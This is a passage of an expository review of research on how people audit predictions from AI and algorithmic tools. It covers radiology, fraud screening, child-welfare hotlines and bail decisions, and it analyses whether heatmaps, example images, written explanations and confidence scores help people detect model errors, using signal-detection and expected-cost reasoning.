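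People who then see the model's prediction have to allow for this overlap, and experts may fail to do so. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without a model's estimated probabilities of disease. The model was more accurate than 78 percent of them. Seeing its estimates moved the radiologists' own probabilities toward the model's but did not improve their diagnoses on average.

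Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists updated their beliefs and found two errors. The radiologists gave the software's estimates too little weight, and they treated the estimates as independent of their own reading. The software and the radiologist look at the same X-ray, so a misleading shadow may affect both, and a radiologist who treats the two opinions as separate evidence counts the shadow twice. According to the paper's theoretical analysis, radiologists who gave the estimates too little weight would still do better with them than without them. Treating the estimates as independent can make some diagnoses worse than they would have been without help.

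Diagnoses in the study were scored against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists, because most of these conditions have no definitive test. Accuracy here therefore means agreement with these radiologists, who could share some of the participants' mistakes.

### How a weaker judge can still help

If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, overruling the model improves accuracy when the auditor is right more often than the model in the cases they overrule. An auditor who is less accurate than the model overall can still improve accuracy by choosing those cases well.

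One way to choose them is by certainty. Suppose the auditor with 85 percent accuracy fits the signal detection model and raises c from 0 to 1.42, so that they reject a prediction only on strong evidence of an error. They would reject about 35 percent of the wrong predictions and 0.7 percent of the correct ones. About 72 percent of the rejections would be right, and replacing the model's answer in those cases would raise accuracy from 95 to 96.1 percent. This gain requires no new knowledge about the cases. It comes from keeping the model's answer when the auditor's own is unreliable, so the auditor must be able to tell when that is.

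The radiologists seem to have had some of this ability. Agarwal and colleagues found that the model's estimates helped when the radiologist was unsure and did harm when the radiologist was confident. The estimates also helped when the model was very confident and did harm when it was uncertain.

#### Intuition

Chen and colleagues asked participants to think aloud while using the model, and sorted the remarks into three kinds of intuition. The first was a feeling about the answer itself. For example, one participant ignored a prediction about a truck driver because they knew that some hauling work pays well. Participants with a weak feeling about the answer studied the explanation more closely and tended to accept the prediction if they found nothing wrong with it.

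The second kind concerned the features, such as how much age should matter to income, or whether "adjunct" in a biography changes the meaning of "university". The third concerned the limits of AI. Some participants distrusted predictions that seemed to depend on gender, and others doubted that a model could handle an oddly written biography. Each kind could lead people to override a correct prediction as easily as a wrong one.

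The next table combines both tasks and both types of explanation in the study.

| Model's prediction | Person's answer alone | Cases | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 69 | 54% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 87 | 15% |
| Right | Right | 183 | 97% |
| Right | Wrong | 77 | 66% |

People were far more likely to reject a wrong prediction if they had already answered the case correctly, but even then they gave up the right answer nearly half the time. When the person and the model had both been wrong, the person seldom went on to find the right answer. Ten of the 13 times this happened, the explanation had shown two similar training cases with their true answers, which gave people new facts. When the model was right and the person had been wrong, the person stayed wrong in a third of cases, most often because their intuition disagreed with the prediction.

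With those similar cases on screen, participants were right 71 percent of the time in both tasks, while the model was right on 62.5 percent of the selected cases. Chen and colleagues present this as people and AI together outperforming either alone. But on ordinary test data, the models were right 80.8 and 75.4 percent of the time. If participants judged the models' correct and incorrect predictions as accurately there as they did in the study, they would score 80.7 and 75.8 percent, about the same as the models. The sample was also small, and most participants had plenty of experience with machine learning.

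Intuition is least helpful when the true pattern is surprising. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, ran a pilot in which people predicted whether defendants would violate the terms of their pretrial release. The model treated a violent charge as a sign that the defendant would comply. One participant thought this was backwards. The researchers suggest that people facing serious charges may behave more carefully because they have more to lose. An auditor who rejects predictions for relying on this pattern will reject some correct ones.

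#### Information the model lacks

A doctor's note may explain a shadow that looks like disease on an X-ray. To test the value of such information, Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the patient's clinical history in some cases but not others. The history included the treating doctor's reasons for ordering the scan, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the software used. Having the history improved the radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the software's estimates did not.

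This kind of knowledge can help even a radiologist who reads X-rays less accurately than the software, because it comes from somewhere other than the X-ray. It also makes the radiologist and the software less likely to share mistakes. Still, the radiologists combined the two sources so poorly that, by the paper's calculations, most cases should go to the radiologist alone or the software alone.

#### Unusual inputs

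A model can fail on cases unlike its training data, and a person may notice that such a case is odd. Liu and colleagues tested this by training models on one part of a dataset and testing them on cases from both that part and another. In the pretrial task, the training data contained only defendants aged 25 or over, and half of the defendants in the test cases were younger. A second task used a different set of defendants, and a third used biographies, with the shortest left out of training. Each task had 1,296 participants, recruited online.

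In the pretrial task, the model was 68.4 percent accurate for the older defendants and 55.0 percent accurate for the younger ones. People working alone were 60.9 and 55.9 percent accurate. Their accuracy was also lower for the younger defendants, but the model's dropped much more, which left people slightly ahead.

With the model's help, people did worse than the model alone on familiar cases in all three tasks. The gap was smaller on unfamiliar cases, but people did not do significantly better than the model under any condition. In the pretrial task, they agreed with fewer of its wrong predictions about younger defendants than about older ones. Under most conditions they also agreed with fewer of its correct predictions, so part of the change was that people were more willing to disagree. In the biography task, people agreed with about as many of the wrong predictions for unfamiliar biographies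 as for familiar ones, but they usually agreed with more of the correct predictions for the unfamiliar ones.

The experiment therefore gives only weak support to the idea that people can correct a model's errors on cases unfamiliar to it. Its participants were laypeople, to whom a 22-year-old defendant does not look unusual. A corrupted scan or a missing record might be easier to notice.

### What happens when professionals override scores

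Professionals usually know more than experimental volunteers, but studies of their work can still mislead if the conditions are artificial. At one online retailer, a model scores orders for risk of fraud. The system automatically approves most low-scoring orders and declines high-scoring ones, so analysts mainly review those in between, using details such as addresses, purchases and account history. In 2021 Jesus and colleagues tested three of these analysts on past orders and reported that explanations of the score significantly improved their accuracy. But in that test half the orders were fraudulent, the analysts could only approve or decline, and all mistakes counted equally.

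Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, repeated the test with the same analysts under conditions closer to their job. This time, 15 percent of the orders were fraudulent, and analysts could pass a doubtful one to a senior colleague. The researchers also counted the cost of mistakes, setting the loss from approving a fraud at three times the order's value and the loss from blocking a legitimate order at 0.8 times its value, including the customer's likely future purchases.

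The table shows four of the seven conditions, each with 500 orders. LIME is Ribeiro and colleagues' method for estimating how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The random explanations highlighted features picked at random.

| Analysts saw the order and | Right decisions | Frauds declined | Legitimate orders declined | Revenue lost | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing else | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 9.5% | 79 |
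| the score | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 8.9% | 51 |
| the score and a LIME explanation | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 11.6% | 58 |
| the score and a random explanation | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 9.0% | 56 |

The score made analysts faster and more accurate but did not measurably reduce the revenue lost. Analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught about as many frauds as before, and missing a fraud cost more than blocking a legitimate order. None of the three explanation methods improved decisions compared with the score alone, and two slowed analysts by about 15 seconds an order. The LIME condition had both the highest accuracy and the highest loss, although its loss was not significantly different from that with the score alone.

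Approving every order would have been right 85 percent of the time, more often than the analysts were in any condition. But it would also have let through every fraud. If fraudulent and legitimate orders were of similar value, it would have lost about 13 percent of revenue, more than the analysts lost in any condition.

It is hard to say which change reversed the earlier finding about explanations. Amarasinghe and colleagues found no significant benefit in ordinary accuracy measures either, so the new way of counting costs can't be the whole reason. They changed the fraud rate, the analysts' choices and the number of orders at the same time. Practice may also have affected the results, because there were only three analysts and they went through the conditions in a fixed order.

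#### Child-welfare calls

Hotline workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scored risk from 1 to 20. The tool also flagged cases with a high predicted risk that the child would be removed from home, and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate those. A technical fault then gave some cases the wrong score, mainly by entering zeros where the records contained other values.

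*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60 percent of those whose score was too low and about 30 percent of the rest. More than half of the investigated cases with too low a score went on to receive services, compared with 15 percent of the other investigated cases. The workers had heard the call and could open the correct records, so they had good grounds for doubting a low score.

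Workers did less well with scores that were too high. They did not investigate 43 percent of the cases flagged by mistake, compared with 34 percent of all flagged cases.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, a follow-up by the same researchers (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), found hints that mistaken flags also misled workers. Workers seemed to investigate wrongly flagged cases more often than similar cases without a flag, and those investigations led to services less often. The two findings are compatible, because a mistaken flag can influence workers less than a correct one and still influence them too much. But there were only 41 wrongly flagged cases, and the difference in investigation rates did not meet the researchers' standard for significance.

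A "wrong" score in these studies is one that differs from what the tool would have shown without the fault, so it may still be accurate about the child. The fault also did not affect cases at random. Among investigated cases with the same corrected score, the odds of receiving services were about 2.8 times as high if the displayed score had been too low. Workers may therefore have recognised danger that even the corrected score understated. Neither paper gives the share of all overrides that were right, because no one knows what an investigation would have found in the cases workers turned away.

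In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers paid attention to extreme risk scores but disregarded those in the middle of the range.

#### Bail judges

The most discouraging evidence about overrides comes from bail hearings in a large city in the eastern United States, where judges see an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain a defendant before trial. They overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain, according to *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

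Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, asked whether these overrides improved decisions. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A judge who releases fewer people will see less of this misconduct even without being better at predicting it. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's release rate, which separates skill from strictness much as d′ is separate from c. Nobody can observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from other judges' results, relying on the nearly random assignment of cases.

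The study found that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. The 90, 10 and 70 percent figures are shares of judges, and the study does not report what share of individual overrides helped.

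The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not identify them by counting overrides. They seem to stand out because they use information that the algorithm lacks. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

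Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other professions. Hoffman, Kahn and Li found in 2018 that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm made worse hires. In 2021 Abaluck and colleagues found that most departures from treatment guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder, were not justified by measurable differences in how patients respond to treatment.

An override can also reflect the personal risk a decision might carry for the person making it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in only some cases. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases, which is consistent with the recommendation making leniency less risky for the judge. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes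 Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while misconduct rates hardly changed.

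## Explanations and confidence scores as evidence of error

Auditors who cannot solve a case themselves have to look for signs of error in what the software shows them. An explanation helps them only if it tends to look different when the prediction is wrong and they can see the difference.

Suppose 10 percent of predictions are wrong, and the heatmap looks scattered for 60 percent of the wrong ones and 20 percent of the correct ones. A scattered heatmap is three times as common among errors, so seeing one triples the odds of an error from 1:9 to 3:9, which raises the probability of an error from 10 to 25 percent. If scattered heatmaps were equally common in both groups, the probability would stay at 10 percent.

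An explanation is faithful if it accurately shows what the model used to make its prediction. A faithful explanation can still fail to help an auditor tell wrong predictions from correct ones. Suppose a classifier recognises terns mainly by the bill and confuses two species whose bills look alike. A faithful heatmap will highlight the bill whether the label is right or wrong. To catch the error, the auditor has to know how the two bills differ, which the heatmap doesn't show.

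### Heatmaps and prototypes

*HIVE* is the broadest test of whether people can see such a difference. Kim and colleagues compared four methods in 19 studies with 50 people each, 950 in all. GradCAM makes a heatmap for an ordinary image classifier after it has made its prediction. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small regions of the image, so its heatmap shows the actual calculation. The other two methods are ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree and checks at each step whether one is present. The researchers tested all four methods on images of birds. They also tested the two heatmap methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 mostly everyday classes.

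For the agreement task, the table counts each confidence rating as belief or disbelief in the prediction. The d′ values are calculated from the published averages.

| Method and photographs | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
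| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

A d′ of 0.15 means that people who saw GradCAM explanations could barely tell wrong labels from correct ones. If 11.41 percent of labels were wrong, as with the classifier in the tern experiment, a label they disbelieved would have only a 13 percent chance of being wrong.

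Kim and colleagues conclude that explanations lead people to believe predictions, which they call confirmation bias. Their data clearly show that people could barely tell right predictions from wrong ones, but there is less support for the claim that explanations caused the belief, because nobody in the study judged predictions without an explanation.

The study had no comparison group without explanations because it hid the class names, and volunteers who saw neither a name nor an explanation would have had nothing to judge. On ImageNet, the names alone would have revealed many errors. Hiding them also ruled out one way an explanation might help in practice, by directing someone who knows the species to the mark that shows whether the label is right.

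In the four-way choice, people shown GradCAM heatmaps for birds picked the correct class 71.2 percent of the time when the model was right but only 26.4 percent, little better than guessing, when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues also asked people which class they thought the model had predicted. They identified it 69.2 percent of the time when the model was right and 53.6 percent when it was wrong. So people could often tell from the heatmaps which class the model had predicted, but not whether the model was right. They seem to have picked the heatmap that looked most convincing, which was usually the one for the model's predicted class.

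The other methods did worse when the model was right. People chose correctly 45.6 percent of the time with BagNet, 54.5 percent with ProtoPNet and 33.8 percent with ProtoTree. When the model was wrong, people chose correctly 32.0 percent of the time with BagNet. The researchers did not test ProtoPNet or ProtoTree on wrong predictions.

The model measures similarity differently from people, which is a more likely cause of ProtoTree's poor result than confusion about decision trees. The correlation between people's ratings of how well a prototype matched the image and the model's scores was 0.06, and an auditor who cannot see why two patches count as similar cannot notice a bad match. Participants seemed to understand decision trees, since they correctly answered 86.5 percent of the questions about a simple example tree.

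Participants still valued the explanations. On average, they wanted a model without explanations to be at least 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it, and 10.9 points more accurate for high-risk uses.

Such ratings are weak evidence of whether an explanation exposes errors. In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) gave 136 people answers to questions about a short text. Half the answers were wrong. Some participants saw words that other people had highlighted to justify the answer, some saw words that software had highlighted, and others saw written reasons or no explanation. Participants found the human highlights more helpful than the machine ones. But those who trusted the AI and liked the explanations more tended to judge the answers less accurately, and accuracy was highest with the highlighting method rated lowest for helpfulness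 and trust.

That pattern is only suggestive. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, and because half the answers were wrong, distrustful people had an advantage whatever they saw. Still, a convincing justification for a wrong answer would plausibly make the error harder to catch.

### Similar examples

Nearest neighbours, the kind of explanation used in the tern experiment, can be more useful when the classes are easy to tell apart. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 lay volunteers to accept or reject a classifier's labels for either ImageNet photographs or photographs of 120 dog breeds. Every volunteer saw a definition of the label and three sample photographs of the class before seeing the classifier's confidence score.

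One group received no additional information. A second group also saw a heatmap from GradCAM, and a third saw one from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that most support the label. A fourth group saw a heatmap from a program that marks the main object in a picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that were nearest to the input.

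The table covers ordinary photographs, half of them mislabelled. The d′ values are again calculated from the published rates.

| Shown besides the score | ImageNet R | ImageNet F | ImageNet d′ | Dogs R | Dogs F | Dogs d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.8% | 14.4% | 1.34 | 41.7% | 24.9% | 0.47 |
| GradCAM | 59.4% | 10.9% | 1.47 | 39.5% | 22.2% | 0.50 |
| Extremal perturbation | 60.3% | 13.3% | 1.37 | 32.5% | 21.0% | 0.35 |
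| Main-object heatmap | 60.4% | 16.2% | 1.25 | 46.2% | 28.8% | 0.46 |
| Nearest photographs | 63.3% | 10.7% | 1.58 | 33.0% | 20.4% | 0.39 |

People were far better at spotting errors among photographs of everyday things than among photographs of dog breeds, whatever explanation they had. Within each set of photographs, the differences in d′ are small enough that they could be due to chance, since each rate is based on only about 300 to 350 judgements.

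A heatmap generated without the classifier did about as well as heatmaps derived from it. GradCAM often highlighted only the main object, whether the label was right or wrong, and a program can do that without access to the classifier.

On ImageNet, people who saw the nearest photographs rejected more wrong labels and fewer correct ones. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a bee-eater, a colourful bird, that the classifier labelled "lorikeet". The lorikeets shown beside it have a blue and orange pattern that the bee-eater lacks, so the mismatch is easy to see. With dogs, the nearest photographs often showed a breed that looked almost identical to the true one. People who saw them rejected fewer wrong labels but also fewer correct ones, so the photographs mainly made people more willing to accept the classifier's label.

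The study also included adversarial images, photographs with tiny alterations that make the classifier fail. Across all images, participants using the nearest photographs made significantly better decisions on ImageNet than with GradCAM, but significantly worse decisions on the dog images than with the confidence score alone.

That second result reverses at ordinary error rates. On the balanced set of unaltered dog photographs, people shown the nearest photographs were right 56.7 percent of the time, compared with 58.3 percent for people shown only the confidence score. But Nguyen and colleagues estimate that with the classifier's natural mix of right and wrong labels, the nearest-photograph group would be right 82.88 percent of the time, more than any other group. About 71 percent of ordinary dog photographs get a correct label with a high confidence score. The nearest-photograph group accepted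 97 percent of those labels, compared with 87 percent for the score-only group.

When a model predicts the wrong class, showing the members of that class most similar to the input can hide the mismatch, as in the tern example. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (Ford and Keane, 2025) tests showing typical members of the class instead.

The method first finds the image regions that matter most for recognising each class. It then builds an average image of the class from the median value of each pixel. For a new prediction, it picks the three training images of the predicted class that are closest to this average in the important regions. These images were less similar to the input than ordinary nearest neighbours were, but more similar to the rest of their class.

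To test the method, Ford and Keane showed 98 people handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script they were unlikely to know. Half of the 36 predictions were wrong. On a five-point scale of correctness, people who saw typical examples rated the wrong predictions 2.49 on average, and people who saw nearest neighbours rated them 2.83. The averages for correct predictions were almost the same, 4.33 and 4.35. People who saw typical examples also decided faster, in about 13 seconds instead of 16.

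Doubt increased where the model was wrong, with no sign of extra doubt about correct predictions, which is what an auditor wants. Typical examples might also have raised doubt about correct predictions, since a correctly labelled but oddly written digit can look wrong beside three typical ones. The improvement was modest, though, and the task used clean images and six classes. Typical examples worked better than nearest ones, but Ford and Keane had no group without explanations, so the study doesn't show whether either kind is better than none.

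### An explanation that gives the answer away

Even a perfectly informative explanation might fail if people misread it. In *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023) built artificial heatmaps to test how much heatmaps could help at best. Participants with some machine learning experience compared two models for detecting buses and trains. One worked properly, while the other had learned from mislabelled photographs and often detected cars instead.

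Twelve of the 15 questions asked which of two models was more likely to classify a given photograph correctly. The researchers drew the "oracle" heatmaps by simple rules, so that the difference between the two models' highlighting always indicated the right answer. They did not tell participants the rules but let them study 32 examples.

People who saw the oracle heatmaps throughout were right 75.6 percent of the time, compared with 67.8 percent for people with no explanation. With about six people in each group, the difference could easily be due to chance, and a real benefit could also have gone undetected. But someone who read the oracle heatmaps perfectly would have scored at least 80 percent, even after getting the other three questions wrong. So at least some participants failed to use information in the heatmaps, and their comments show that they interpreted the highlighting in very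 different ways.

The numbers do not apply to auditing, because choosing between two models is a different task from accepting or rejecting one prediction. People auditing predictions probably have the same difficulty reading an unfamiliar display.

### When checking is cheaper than solving

Fok and Weld proposed in 2024 that explanations help when they let a person verify the AI's recommendation, which most explanations don't do. As Pafla and colleagues note in citing this argument, a heatmap may show that a region mattered to the model, but it doesn't let the person check the answer. By contrast, a worked solution to an equation lets the reader check each line without having to find the solution themselves.

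Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people will check an AI's answer more often when an explanation makes checking much easier and when a correct answer is worth more to them. A person can do the task alone, check the AI's answer, or accept it without checking. Accepting it takes no effort but risks a mistake.

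When the task is to answer a question about a short passage, reading an explanation takes about as much effort as reading the passage, so a person who wasn't going to read the passage carefully has little reason to read the explanation carefully. This could explain why many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations.

To vary the effort, the researchers used mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the exit and was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions, a highlighted line showed its route through the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, this line crossed a wall, so a person could find the error by following the line. The experiments, with 731 participants in all, changed one thing at a time:

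- **The size of the maze.** In small mazes, people accepted wrong exits about as often with the highlighted route as without it. In medium mazes the difference was not clear enough to count. In the largest mazes, 50 squares by 50, the route reduced misses.
- **The form of the explanation.** Some people got the route as written directions ("left, up, right") instead of a line. They accepted more wrong exits than people who saw the line, and no fewer than people who had no explanation.
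- **The visibility of the error.** When the line turned blue after crossing a wall, none of the 15 people in that condition accepted a wrong exit.
- **The reward.** People accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned 50 cents than when it earned 1 cent.

The most informative comparison is between the line and the written directions, which describe the same route and so contain the same evidence of error. People missed more errors with the directions because checking them against the maze takes more work.

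Vasconcelos and colleagues set out to measure misses, where people accept a wrong answer from the AI. Misses also fall when people become more suspicious of every answer. In the largest mazes, however, the highlighted route raised overall accuracy as well, and most of the AI's answers there were right. Any extra false rejections therefore cannot have cancelled out the gain from fewer misses.

The mazes were an unusually favourable case because the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visibly broken route and every correct answer with a sound one. Real explanations seldom separate right from wrong so cleanly, and in many tasks, such as identifying a tern's species, people can't verify an answer the way they can by tracing a route through a maze. The experiments show what happens when a reliable sign of error becomes easier to read, but not how to produce one.

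#### Evidence and written explanations in fact-checking

Fact-checking is a more realistic test because a reader can compare a verdict with its sources. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims, each with a language model's verdict of true or false. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use the verdict or do more research, and everyone could open two evidence documents with a click.

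One group saw a written explanation of the verdict, a second saw an explanation of why the model was more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and a certainty score. In the table, "do more research" counts as a rejection.

| | Explanation of the verdict | Explanation of the uncertainty | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts rejected (R) | 60.5% | 67.9% | 64.5% |
| Correct verdicts rejected (F) | 23.9% | 28.6% | 27.2% |
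| d′ | 0.98 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

All three groups were about equally good at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, and they did not differ significantly in how often they used the AI's verdict. But people who had a written explanation were less likely to open all the documents, presumably because the explanation summarised them.

This fits the effort account fairly well. Everyone could check the verdict against evidence that was one click away, so an explanation added little except convenience. People also used the evidence much more than in studies that provide only links to outside sources. Warren and colleagues report that 64 percent of participants opened both documents for every claim, while in earlier work 10 to 28 percent followed links.

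But the experiment cannot show that the evidence improved anyone's judgement, because every group had it. Choosing more research is also easier than declaring a verdict wrong, so some people who rejected correct verdicts may have thought the verdict was probably right but wanted to be sure.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the easiest sign of error to read because it is a single number. It is most useful when it is calibrated, meaning that predictions with a score of 80 percent are right 80 percent of the time.

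A calibrated score leads directly to a rule for rejecting. Let p be the probability that the prediction is correct, m the cost of a miss and r the cost of a false rejection. Accepting the prediction has an expected cost of (1 − p)m, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pr. Rejecting is cheaper when:

p < m / (m + r)

If accepting a wrong prediction is as bad as rejecting a correct one, the auditor should reject predictions with a confidence score below 50 percent. If accepting a wrong prediction is three times as bad, the threshold rises to 75 percent, and if it is ten times as bad, to 91 percent.

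When there are only two possible answers, the model's confidence score never falls below 50 percent, because the model predicts the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. If rejecting a correct answer is as bad as accepting a wrong one, a calibrated score therefore never justifies a rejection by itself, and the auditor needs some other reason to think the model is wrong.

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000. Participants answered first and then chose between their own answer and the model's. Half of them were told how many times out of ten the model was correct on similar people.

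People who saw the model's confidence score switched to its answer more often when the score was above 80 percent, with little difference at lower levels. People who did not see the score relied on the model about equally at every level. But the final answers were no more accurate with the score than without it.

The reason seems to be that when the model was unsure, people were even less likely to be right than it was. They were right 65 percent of the time and the model 75 percent, and the model was more accurate at every level of confidence. Low confidence was a correct sign that the model might be wrong, but it would be more useful to an auditor who could pass the case to a specialist.

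Zhang and colleagues also showed nine other people a bar chart of how much each attribute, such as age or occupation, had pushed the prediction up or down. When the bars nearly balance, the model's confidence is low, so the chart contained much of the same information as the confidence score. Yet these people relied on the model equally at every level of confidence. Nine people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result would be consistent with adding up bars taking more effort than reading a number.

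#### Scores without a person

If confidence scores are reliable enough, a program can audit the predictions. Nguyen and colleagues tested a rule that accepts every label with a score above a fixed limit and rejects the rest. The best limits were 0.55 for ImageNet and 0.50 for dogs, close to the 50 percent in the formula. The rule made the right decision for 80.79 percent of the ImageNet photographs and 81.14 percent of the dog photographs, compared with about 73 and 77 percent for accepting almost every label.

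The paper reports that on ImageNet, people shown only the score reached 84.79 percent, better than this rule, and people also shown a heatmap reached up to 88.77 percent. On dogs, only people shown the nearest photographs beat the rule.

These comparisons favor the people, because the estimates for people leave out about a fifth of the photographs, those with scores between 0.3 and 0.4 or between 0.6 and 0.8, while the figures for the rule include them. Of the remaining photographs, the rule correctly judges the three-quarters whose scores clearly point the right way and misjudges the 6 to 8 percent whose scores are clearly misleading. If it is correct on about half of the rest, its accuracy is about 84 percent on both sets. People shown only the score would then match the rule on ImageNet, and every group would do worse than the rule on dogs.

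People could help most when the confidence score is misleading, but they caught few of the wrong labels that had high scores. Volunteers who saw only the score rejected 67 percent of the wrong dog labels with low scores and 26 percent of those with high scores. On ImageNet, they rejected 79 and 43 percent. Every group in the study saw the scores, so the photographs themselves may explain some of this gap. A mislabelled dog with a high score may look very much like the wrong breed.

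Warren and colleagues' experiment shows more directly that people follow a score even when it is uninformative. The researchers balanced the claims so that high-certainty verdicts were wrong as often as low-certainty ones. Participants still used 63 percent of the high-certainty verdicts and 47 percent of the low-certainty ones. Relying more on high-certainty verdicts would be sensible if the scores were calibrated, but here it could not help participants tell right verdicts from wrong ones.

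### What an ideal auditor could gain

When an explanation fails to help, either it contains too little evidence of error or people do not use the evidence it contains. *HIVE* alone does not show which. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose distinguishing the two by calculating how well an ideal decision-maker would do with the same information.

This ideal agent knows how often each signal occurs with each true state of the world and always makes the decision with the best expected score. The value of a signal is how much it raises the agent's average score.

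Suppose an auditor sees 100 predictions, of which 20 are wrong, and accepting a wrong prediction is as bad as rejecting a correct one. With no other information, an ideal auditor accepts everything and makes 80 correct decisions. If the predictions come with explanations that look odd for 12 of the 20 wrong predictions and 8 of the 80 correct ones, the ideal auditor rejects those 20 and makes 84 correct decisions. The explanations therefore allow 4 more correct decisions per 100. If real auditors make only 1 more, they get a quarter of the possible improvement.

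If the explanation also looked odd for 20 of the correct predictions, odd explanations would still occur at a higher rate among errors. But only 12 of the 32 predictions with odd explanations would be wrong, so the agent would still accept every prediction, and the explanation would not improve its decisions. If a miss were three times as bad as a false rejection, rejecting all 32 would prevent 36 units of harm and cause 20, so the explanation would be useful again.

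Guo and colleagues prove that an ideal agent that makes full use of the input gains nothing from an explanation. Software computes the explanation from the input and the prediction, so it contains no information about the case that isn't already in those two. An explanation can therefore help only people who don't extract everything from the input themselves. Because nobody extracts everything, the researchers also measure what the explanation adds to people's own decisions. They give the agent the decisions people made without the explanation, then add the explanation and measure how much the agent improves.

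They applied this to two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive or negative. Most of the explanations added almost nothing to what the ideal agent could learn from people's unaided decisions, and showing them to people changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. The problem was that the explanations carried too little new information, which researchers could have found before the main experiment by running a trial without explanations.

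In the other experiment, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Heatmaps raised their accuracy by 10 points and similar examples raised it by 8. But heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7, which suggests that much of the gain depended little on what the explanations contained. Zhang and colleagues had already noted that the model in this experiment was right 87 percent of the time, compared with 51 percent for unaided people, and that the displays made people accept more of its predictions, right or wrong. Following such a model more closely makes people more accurate even if they get no better at catching its errors.

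In a third test, a language model simulated human judges who had to decide from another model's internal features whether that model had learned from toxic comments. The simulated judges used the features poorly. They kept improving as they saw up to five features but remained well below the best possible performance, while the ideal agent gained almost nothing from seeing more than three.

The ideal agent's score is an estimate. No dataset contains enough examples to show how often each exact image or text goes with each answer, so the researchers have to group similar cases, and the score depends on how they group them.

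Guo and colleagues also reject Fok and Weld's claim that an explanation must let people verify the recommendation. They argue that an explanation may provide little information about the right answer by itself and still help people make better use of what they know. For example, a sign that the model is unreliable on a certain kind of case may prompt a doctor to rely on her own examination.

The two accounts are useful for different questions, as the mazes show. A highlighted route and a list of written directions are equally useful to an ideal agent, which reads both without effort, but people caught more errors with the highlighted route. Calculating the ideal score can show that people are leaving evidence unused. Finding out whether effort is the reason takes an experiment that changes the effort and keeps the evidence the same.

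## Why wrong predictions are accepted

An auditor may accept a wrong prediction because they barely noticed the signs of the error (low sensitivity, d′) or because they noticed them but wanted stronger evidence before rejecting the prediction (a high rejection threshold, c).

### The pull of a displayed answer

People who see an answer before working out their own tend to give one closer to it. *HIVE* found that people believe explained predictions, which may be an example of this, but the study had no group without explanations. An experiment needs a group that answers the same questions without seeing the displayed answer to show that the answer causes people to miss errors.

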